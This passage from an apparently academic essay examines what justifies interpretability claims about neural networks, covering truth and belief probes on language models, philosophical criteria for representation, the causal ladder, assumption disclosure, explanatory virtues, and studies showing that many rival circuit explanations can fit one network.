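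Mitchell concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models. She suspects they rely on much larger collections of local rules. The Othello experiments don't settle whether she is right, because a network can use local rules to build a representation that works very well for its task. But they suggest how to investigate the question. For the seating puzzles, researchers could train a probe to read each person's seat, edit one seat, and check whether the model then accepts and rejects the right statements about the other two.

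## Probes for truth and belief in language models

Othello-GPT was unusually easy to study because the rules of the game determine both the state of the board and the effect an edit should have. Researchers have much less to go on when they ask whether a language model believes that Paris is in France. This question matters in practice because a method that could read a model's beliefs might reveal when the model writes something it internally marks as false. Several philosophers have therefore proposed general criteria that an internal state must meet to count as a representation or a belief. These criteria are another candidate for a global warrant because anyone could apply them to any network. Truth probes are a hard test of this idea because people disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all.

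### Training a probe on true and false statements

A truth probe works like a probe for sentiment, except that the labels record whether each statement is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes an early set of truth probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest were false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". They ran the statements through Facebook's language model OPT 6.7b and trained probes on the activation at the end of each one. Only an activation at the end can reflect the whole statement, because in this kind of model a word's activation depends only on that word and the words before it. To check that the probes generalized, Azaria and Mitchell trained them on five subjects and tested them on the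 sixth, where accuracy was fairly high.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and added a seventh set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were between 69% and 97% accurate on the subject left out of the training data. They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

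The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly. For "extra training", the researchers also trained the probes on the original affirmative statements about the test subject and negated statements about the other subject.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
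| Negated facts, extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe that detected truth correctly should do about as well on the negated facts as on the originals. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get most answers wrong, scoring about 19% at layer 52. The actual score was 37.3%, between the two but closer to that of a probe that ignored "not". The probe may have responded partly to whether the words in a statement usually go together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanied truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

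Adding more negated statements to the training data would probably help, but they think there is a deeper problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth value they know, and on those statements many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might detect that a statement is commonly believed, sounds like Wikipedia, or is easy to check online. Labeling mistakes make this worse. The "true" scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true, but many textbooks teach it, so a probe that detects what textbooks say would match the label.

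The labels also record whether a statement is true, whereas a lie detector has to detect whether the model believes it. When the model is mistaken about a statement, the output of a perfect belief probe should therefore differ from the label.

### A method without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use labels. It starts from pairs made up of a statement *x⁺* and its negation *x⁻*. If *p(x)* is the probe's output for a statement, a number between 0 and 1, then each pair contributes two terms to the loss that training minimises:

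consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two outputs add to 1, as they should if the model treats one statement as true and the other as false. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would minimize the first term but add 0.25 to the loss for each pair. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the language model is, so researchers can't treat them as the model's degrees of confidence.

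Neither term mentions truth. Compare a probe that detects truth with one that detects whether a statement lacks the word "not":

| Statement | Truth probe | Negation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 0 |

Both probes have a loss of 0, but the first is right about all four statements and the second about only two.

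Burns and colleagues anticipated this problem. To hide whether a statement was affirmative or negated, they adjusted each group's activations separately, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With this adjustment, linear probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. However, accuracy ranged from 84.8% for UnifiedQA to 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same general design as ChatGPT.

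When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50–57%. A CCS probe can't score below 50%, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the answers of a probe that is usually wrong can be reversed. The probe at the last layer had an average output of 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. The probe at layer 52 had learned something else, but was only 50.2% accurate.

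The adjustment prevents a linear probe from separating the two groups perfectly in its training data. Once each group's average is zero, the probe's weighted sum has the same average in both groups, so it can't be high for every affirmative statement and low for every negated one. But the detailed results come from probes with a hidden layer, which can use subtler differences. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the linear version of CCS, although the other methods that Levinstein and Herrmann tried were no more accurate.

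They accept that a better adjustment might hide the negation. Their more basic objection is that a probe for a property other than truth can also have a low loss. Their better example of such a property is being believed by most people. Wherever most people have a view, they usually believe either the statement or its negation, but not both. Their other example, being "true and commonly believed", doesn't quite work. If a fact is true but obscure, neither the statement nor its negation has this property, so a probe for it would output 0 for both and have a loss of 1.

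In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the stronger example of truth in another possible world. In a world just like ours except that Paris is in Spain, the true statements still obey every law of logic, so no test of consistency could distinguish a probe for truth in that world from a probe for truth in ours. They add that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. Labels would easily separate these two probes, since "Paris is in Spain" is false, but labels can't separate truth from common belief on settled facts.

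### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She considers these criteria components that different theories of representation can share, not a complete definition.

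The information criterion is easy to test, because a probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to meet it. To test the second criterion, researchers make an activation less informative about the property, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network gets worse at its task. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She considers every successful probe that might plausibly extract the information as those layers do, for example because it is linear and no larger than necessary. An edit *a* makes the activation *h* less informative if, for every such probe *g*,

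H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where *H* measures how uncertain the probe's answer is. To check that the edit leaves other properties alone, researchers train probes for those too. For each such probe *g′*, the answers before and after the edit should be nearly the same:

D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The network's output must also get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a language model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children", and researchers remove information about whether the subject is singular. The model should then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switched from "is" to "was" instead, the edit must have disturbed something else.

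To test for misrepresentation, researchers look at inputs that the network gets wrong. They edit the activation so that the stand-in probes' outputs move towards the correct label, again without changing other properties. If the network's output improves as expected, the original activation had misrepresented the property.

Harding calls these tests idealised. Nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, so researchers must sample probes and control for the properties that matter to rival explanations. They need stronger or weaker evidence depending on what they want to explain. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

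### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. Two of them, accuracy and use, resemble Harding's. Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should have learned the answer, and use requires that the model relies on them to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

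They justify accuracy on the grounds that we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it succeeds, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy.

The other two criteria, coherence and uniformity, apply to belief in particular. Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs be consistent with each other and extend to combinations of statements. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. A method that can decode the model's belief in each of two statements should also work on the statement that joins them with "and".

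Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against it from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that truth seemed to correspond to different directions in activation space for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes worked better at later layers as statements became more complex. If this pattern is regular enough, one method might still work for all statements, provided it specified which layer to read.

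It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of the Othello board, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other states. A deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but writes different things. One test is to reverse the state thought to represent truth while the model judges a statement, and see whether it answers "true" or "false" less accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing whether the belief affects practical advice. Suppose a user wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers reverse the model's belief that 75 is bigger than 50, the model should recommend the $75 record player because it now treats $75 as the lower price.

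### Applying the criteria to one probe

The probe for layer 52 of LLaMA 30b was right about 81.0% of the scientific facts and 37.3% of the negated ones. Suppose the model's task is to say whether a statement is true.

The activations meet Harding's information criterion on affirmative statements, since the probe did much better than guessing on a subject that was not in its training data. The probe would be right only about 59% of the time on an equal mix of affirmative and negated facts, so how much information it finds about truth depends on which statements the task includes.

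A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and assuming the opposite. These predictions are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly without revealing anything that the model treats as true.

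To test whether a model uses a representation of truth, researchers would edit the activations until plausible truth probes gave uncertain outputs, and check that the model's choice between "true" and "false" also became less certain. Controlling for rival properties would be harder. On settled facts, an edit that disturbed a probe for truth would probably also disturb a probe for common belief, because the two give almost the same answers. Researchers would do better to test popular misconceptions, where the common belief is false.

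The negated facts are a good place to look for misrepresentation. If the state that the probe reads represents truth, it is wrong about 63% of them, but if it represents whether the words usually go together, it may be right about most of them. If the model itself gives wrong answers about some negated facts, and editing the state to match the correct labels improves those answers, that would suggest the state had misrepresented their truth. But if the model already answers correctly where the probe is wrong, the mistakes are probably the probe's.

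By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the probe is reasonably accurate on affirmative facts but not on negated ones, and it clearly fails on coherence. If a probe is right about only one of a statement and its negation, it must have classified both as true or both as false. If the negated facts are typical of the whole set, this happened in at least 81.0 − 37.3 = 43.7% of pairs. It would be very hard to interpret someone who was this inconsistent about nearly half of all scientific facts, believing, for example, both that the earth orbits the sun and that it doesn't.

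The evidence on uniformity is mixed. When the researchers left one subject at a time out of the training data, probes at layer 52 scored from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capital cities, so they did generalize to some extent across subjects. The result for capitals is inflated because that set overlaps with the one on cities, and the result for elements may be low because the model has learned little chemistry. But the probe didn't generalize to negated statements, even on the same subject.

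LLaMA 30b was released in 2023 and is much less capable than current models, which may represent negation more consistently. The results are stronger evidence that a probe can look successful without tracking truth than that language models have no beliefs.

### Whether the states are about the world

Philosophers also disagree about what the activations of language models represent, and whether any of them are like beliefs. Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon argue in the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025) that neither probing nor intervention studies have found in state-of-the-art models the internal representations that belief would require. They conclude only that it may be premature to say that the models have beliefs, and present their argument as a guide for further research.

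Emily Bender and colleagues, and Murray Shanahan, have argued that language models only predict which words follow others, and so can't be tracking the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but accurate beliefs about companies help her make it. Tracking what is true may similarly help a model predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't have beliefs, but as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge, it leaves open whether models do have them.

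Teleosemantics raises a different challenge. On this family of theories, what a state represents depends on the history of selection that produced it. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past because such things were usually food for its ancestors, so it makes a mistake if it swallows something inedible. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies this idea to language models, with training as the selection process. It concludes that after a model's initial training on text, its activations represent which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If this is right, even an ideal truth probe might find only a state that represents what people believe. The paper argues, however, that a system can understand things without states directed at the world.

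Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that models trained only on text could represent the world. He starts from findings that some activations are arranged like things outside the model. In one study, for example, terms for similar colours had similar activations. He warns that this isn't enough for representation, since the activations might instead mirror how people use colour words, which in turn mirrors the colours. The model must also exploit the match, meaning that its later processing is sensitive to how the activations are arranged and its success depends on how well that arrangement fits the world.

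Williams illustrates the first condition with an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on models that answered questions about capital cities. Adding a vector changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and the same vector worked for other countries, turning "China" into "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams says researchers must determine whether a model has this kind of sensitivity "on a case-by-case basis", because a model might respond to one relation between activations and ignore another.

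His second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about geography but would correctly predict what people are likely to write next. Williams uses the model's training to decide whether its task is to get the geography right or to predict text. The first stage of training rewards likely continuations of a text, while later training with human feedback rewards answers people prefer.

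Probing alone couldn't settle the Kraków case. The model's activations, its answer and the effect of every edit are the same whether its task is to report geography or to predict text. The two readings differ only over whether "Warsaw" is a mistake, which depends on a theory of content. Harding avoids this problem by specifying the task in advance, so a researcher who uses her criteria has already decided what counts as success.

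In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world, and think the overall evidence for this is strong. They survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour, mirroring the structure of the world and arising through selection, and argue that language models satisfy all five. They are unsure whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. Levinstein's criticism of truth probes is consistent with this view, because a model can have representations that current probes fail to find. However, their main example of successful probing is Othello-GPT, which gives much less support to claims about a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody can calculate the answer.

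### From criteria to conclusions

Both sets of criteria are general, but they specify what must be true of a state for it to represent something, not what evidence would justify concluding that it does. Similarly, the definition of an element applies to every substance, but a chemist still has to find out whether a given sample meets it.

The criteria also leave some decisions to researchers in each case. To apply Harding's criteria, they must decide which probes resemble the later layers, which rival properties to control for and what change in the output to expect. Some of these decisions carry over to other cases. For example, the way transformers process activations is a reason to include linear probes when studying any transformer. But researchers should control for different properties when they study truth than when they study parts of speech. The rule is general, as Davey's view allows,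 but most of the work is still in establishing the facts of each case.

Deciding whether a model's internal state counts as a belief involves choices that facts don't settle. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their criteria for belief partly because researchers would have little use for a state they had to decode differently on every subject. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a state is uniform enough to call a belief.

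Still, if a model marked truth in the same way on every subject, a probe that worked on cities and companies could also reveal what the model believed about economics. This uniformity would be a warranting fact, much like the uniformity of elements in Norton's example. But researchers can check for it only on subjects where they already know the answers. To use the probe on other subjects, as they want to, they need a reason to think that the model treats settled and disputed questions alike. Another model might store truth differently, so they would need to check this again for that model.

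The criteria are more useful for rejecting claims about belief than for establishing them. If a probe classifies a statement and its negation the same way nearly half the time, its outputs aren't a coherent set of beliefs. Researchers can tell this without knowing how the later layers work or what else correlates with truth. The model may still have beliefs that the probe doesn't detect.

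## General rules proposed for all interpretability claims

Several recent papers propose rules about evidence that are meant to cover every interpretability claim, which the criteria for representation and belief leave out. Some of these rules limit how strong a claim researchers can make from a given kind of evidence, and others help them choose between rival explanations. A rule that could justify accepting a conclusion about any network would be a global warrant.

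### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues base their rule on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Claims about association, on the lowest rung, concern what tends to occur together. Claims about intervention, on the middle rung, concern what happens on average when someone changes something. Counterfactual claims, on the top rung, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The rule is that a claim shouldn't be on a higher rung than the evidence for it.

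One of their examples is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. If adding the vector makes the model refuse more requests, researchers may conclude that the model has an internal variable for refusal. The table applies the ladder to this case.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from the activations | The activations carry information about refusals | Whether the model uses the information |
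| Intervention | Adding the vector makes refusals more common over a set of prompts | The vector can control refusals on such prompts | Whether the model normally uses this direction, and whether it affects other things too |
| Counterfactual | A particular refusal would not have occurred without the direction | The direction was necessary for that refusal | Whether the same is true of other refusals |

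In symbols, the intervention shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv))

changes with α. Here *y* is the output, *v* is the vector, α is its strength, and "do" means that researchers set the activation themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

An average effect can hide what happens in particular cases. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, but only 20 after researchers remove a direction from its activations. The model may now answer 40 of the requests it originally refused, with no other changes. Or it could answer all 60 and refuse 20 that it originally answered. The average effect is the same, but the direction was necessary for two-thirds of the original refusals in the first case and for all of them in the second.

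Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for cases like refusal. Researchers can run a network twice on the same request, with and without the refusal direction, and see whether the refusal disappears, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Deciding what to compare is harder. Researchers have to choose what to put in place of the removed activation and whether to let later layers compensate, and the answer may depend on these choices, so Joshi and colleagues rightly insist that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed.

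They also put the word "represents" on the top rung, but counterfactual evidence can't always determine what a state represents. In the example of Poland moving its capital to Kraków, we could know all the counterfactuals and still disagree about whether "Warsaw" was a mistake.

A high rung does not guarantee generality either. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder trained on chat conversations. The feature failed to generalise when the same model processed text from the web.

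### An audit of what papers claim

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read the papers with some human oversight and placed the method and the wording of each claim on the ladder. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored, or 53.5%.

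Seven language models then reclassified the same claims using identical instructions. The share classified as exceeding the evidence ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, the share fell from 53.5% to 42% under the new procedure.

The models agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. On 48% of the claims, all seven models agreed about whether the wording exceeded the evidence. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the models were right, because they may have learned the same habits of interpretation from the same texts.

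Much of the disagreement is probably about words. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung of the ladder, so a paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a property overclaims by two rungs. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, and by that standard the same paper doesn't overclaim. The audit also ignored hedges such as "may encode" when it placed claims on the ladder.

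Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the audit measures how readers might misunderstand a claim, not what its authors meant or whether the finding is sound. The audit is good evidence that the field lacks settled terms for causal claims, but its percentages depend too much on the annotator to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports.

### Disclosing assumptions

A claim can be on the right rung and still depend on an unstated assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state such assumptions, as economists do. For example, an economist comparing the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course might assume that, after allowing for age and education, the two groups don't differ in any other way that affects wages. This is an identification assumption,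 a condition under which the evidence is enough to determine the causal effect.

Lin and Liu propose that researchers should:

1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a section of their own, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
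5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this to a circuit (a set of connected components that performs a task) that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by activation patching in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Ann". Lin and Liu think the claim requires at least three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't switch on another route, and that the measure of success captures the behaviour.

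The assumption about other routes matters because patching can produce the expected change in output through a pathway that is normally dormant, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues later showed. A researcher who saw only that change could easily mistake the pathway for the one the model ordinarily uses.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the smaller one, a single coder examined ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without separately stating what would make that score evidence of a cause.

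Two coders classified the 30 papers in the larger audit using only abstracts and details such as the title and venue. Lin and Liu call it a robust finding that none of the papers has a dedicated section. However, coders can't tell from an abstract whether the main text contains such a section, so this result adds little to the smaller audit.

The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding scheme could also lower agreement.

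Readers can't check an assumption unless they know what it is, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu accept that researchers might respond with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory lists. Reviewers would need to know a lot about the particular network and method to do this.

### From a measurement to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues cover more of the route from evidence to explanation. Their preliminary principle is that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers made the measurement. They then draw five principles from the history of neuroscience, which ask researchers to:

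- Treat the choice of what to explain the behaviour with, such as single neurons or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
- Distinguish whether a component matters from what it does.
- Distinguish what each component does from how the components work together.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the original choice in light of it.

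A study needn't address all five or take them in order, and later results may send researchers back to an earlier question.

We can know what components do without knowing how they are organised, as an experiment on mice illustrates. Before a mouse moves, activity in a region on each side of its brain predicts the coming movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the activity and help to restore it in the other.

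This inference is good because the possible arrangements would produce different results and the experiment could tell them apart. Researchers who follow the principle will ask how the components work together, but they still have to think of the right possibilities and find an intervention that separates them. For a circuit in a language model, the possibilities and the intervention would both be different.

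Testing which results stay the same can also change what researchers claim. Hu and colleagues report that when sparse autoencoders are trained several times on the same network, the individual directions may change while the larger subspaces they occupy are reproducible. This is a reason to make claims about the subspaces, but the finding comes from comparing autoencoders, and another method's results may be stable at a different level.

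### Explanatory virtues

None of these rules directly settles which of two rival explanations is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to do so with explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They were responding partly to a case in which two research teams gave inconsistent but seemingly valid accounts of how the same model solved a mathematical task. They apply inference to the best explanation to interpretability as a whole and, unlike Lipton in his list of lovely qualities, define most of the virtues mathematically.

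If *E* is an explanation, its accuracy is the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to develop it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. A precise explanation makes specific predictions. A unifying one connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are simple, appeal to general laws and are hard to vary, meaning that researchers can't easily adjust them to fit awkward results. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

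log P(data | E) − k(E),

where *k(E)* measures its complexity.

Suppose *E* takes 10 bits to state and gives each of eight yes-or-no observations a probability of ½. With base-2 logarithms, its score is −8 − 10 = −18. A slightly modified version gives each observation a probability of 1 but takes 20 bits to state, so its score is 0 − 20 = −20, which is lower than *E*'s. But if researchers already have a concept that shortens the modified explanation to 12 bits, its score rises to −12, which is higher than *E*'s, even though the network and the data are unchanged.

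Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this kind of dependence when they define conciseness as the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. They offer two other measures of simplicity, the number of entities an explanation posits and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and leave open which measure is right for interpretability. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's simplicity by how few directions it uses at a time, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work in which using description length instead avoided some unwanted splitting of features.

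They are most optimistic about compact proofs. Researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy on a task is at least some value. A good explanation allows a short proof with a bound close to the true accuracy. This tests simplicity and accuracy together, and a bad explanation can't yield a false guarantee, because the proof has to be valid. But a valid proof doesn't rule out another mechanism that would allow an equally good one, and nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

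Whether the virtues indicate truth is also an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly rely on arguments about science in general, where simple and unified theories have often succeeded. But training might give networks many overlapping rules, as it seems to have done in Othello-GPT, and then a preference for simple explanations would mislead researchers.

### Many explanations of one small network

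These rules are hardest to apply when several explanations pass the same checks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

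| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. By matching neurons to logical steps, they could interpret each circuit in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

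Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only the two algorithms in the table, but found 159 matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

Some of this variety is harmless. A network can calculate "A or B" in two places, and then two claims about where it does so are both true. All 85 circuits can likewise be sufficient for the behaviour, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues overstate the problem by counting explanations as incompatible whenever they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two algorithms are more troubling, because researchers who tested only one would have got perfect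 results and might well have concluded that it was how the network works.

The ladder doesn't help to choose between the algorithms, because both have passed the same interventions. Lin and Liu's rule would require researchers to disclose their assumption that the match is unique, which would at least reveal the weak point. Neither algorithm is clearly simpler. Each combines three two-input steps, so they tie if negations aren't counted. If each negation counts as a step, the first needs four steps and the second five. Preferring the first algorithm for this reason would require evidence that training penalises negations, but a network can usually negate an input just by using a negative weight.

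The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left fewer neurons free to support alternative explanations.

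These networks are tiny and very different from language models. Méloux and colleagues also examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, but the researchers couldn't search those layers. Their results refute the assumption that passing the usual tests guarantees a unique explanation, but don't show how many explanations a typical language model allows.

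### Different analyses, opposite conclusions

In practice, researchers can rarely list every explanation. They choose a method and settings and report what they find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether the conclusion would hold under different reasonable choices. The study examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name, and varied seven aspects of the analysis, including how to switch off components and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends on a few components in the late layers.

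Mahale planned the analysis in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. Two of these analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other about location. One attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers (41.1% of analyses), and the other to a few components, mainly in the late layers (28.5%).

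Ignoring the number of components, 47.9% of the statements named early layers, 43.6% late layers and 8.5% middle layers. The chance that two analyses named different layers was therefore about

1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) = 0.573.

Much of this conflict comes from differences in circuit size. About 84% of the statements describing large circuits named early layers, and 74% of those describing small circuits named late layers. An analyst who keeps 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections and one who keeps ten aren't really answering the same question. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the statements named different layers in 27.1% of pairs. That rate is a fairer estimate of how often the location depends on an arbitrary choice, and it's still far too high for an audit.

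Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on only about half of the examples. A stricter test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour might have removed many of them, along with some of the disagreement. Standardizing any single setting would not have removed all of it, however. Even if everyone had used the same measure of success, the most influential setting, the statements would still have differed in 59.4% of pairs.

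Mahale proposes that a company list all the defensible ways to analyse its system, and file a statement only if a large enough share of the analyses support it. He considers requirements of 80%, 90% and 95%, all well above the 41.1% in his study. This rule protects against analysts who choose the settings that suit them, but agreement doesn't guarantee that a statement is informative. When circuits had 10,000 connections, every analysis gave the same statement, but randomly chosen circuits of that size also all gave a single statement. An analyst who fixed the size at 10,000 would pass Mahale's test without having learned much about the model. A comparison with random circuits, like the tests on random networks, could expose this failure.

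The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that two researchers can both follow the causal ladder and disclose all their assumptions, yet identify different parts of the same network. To decide between their answers, someone would have to find out which measure of success and which way of removing components suit this model.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

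Researchers often assign a role to an attention head when removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a stronger test. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

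Quirke studied three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, Qwen 2.5, he looked at heads involved in adding and subtracting clock times. Removing five of them reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, equivalent to cutting its probability to about 15% of its original value. Removing them harmed performance on other tasks much less. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, and Quirke's probes could read task information from the selected heads. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the leading head helps the model select addition or subtraction.

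Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. As a control, he also moved an activation between two prompts that asked for the same operation, and the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The rise was no larger when the operations differed, so there was no sign that the activation had carried the operation in particular. It had apparently carried general information about the prompt it came from.

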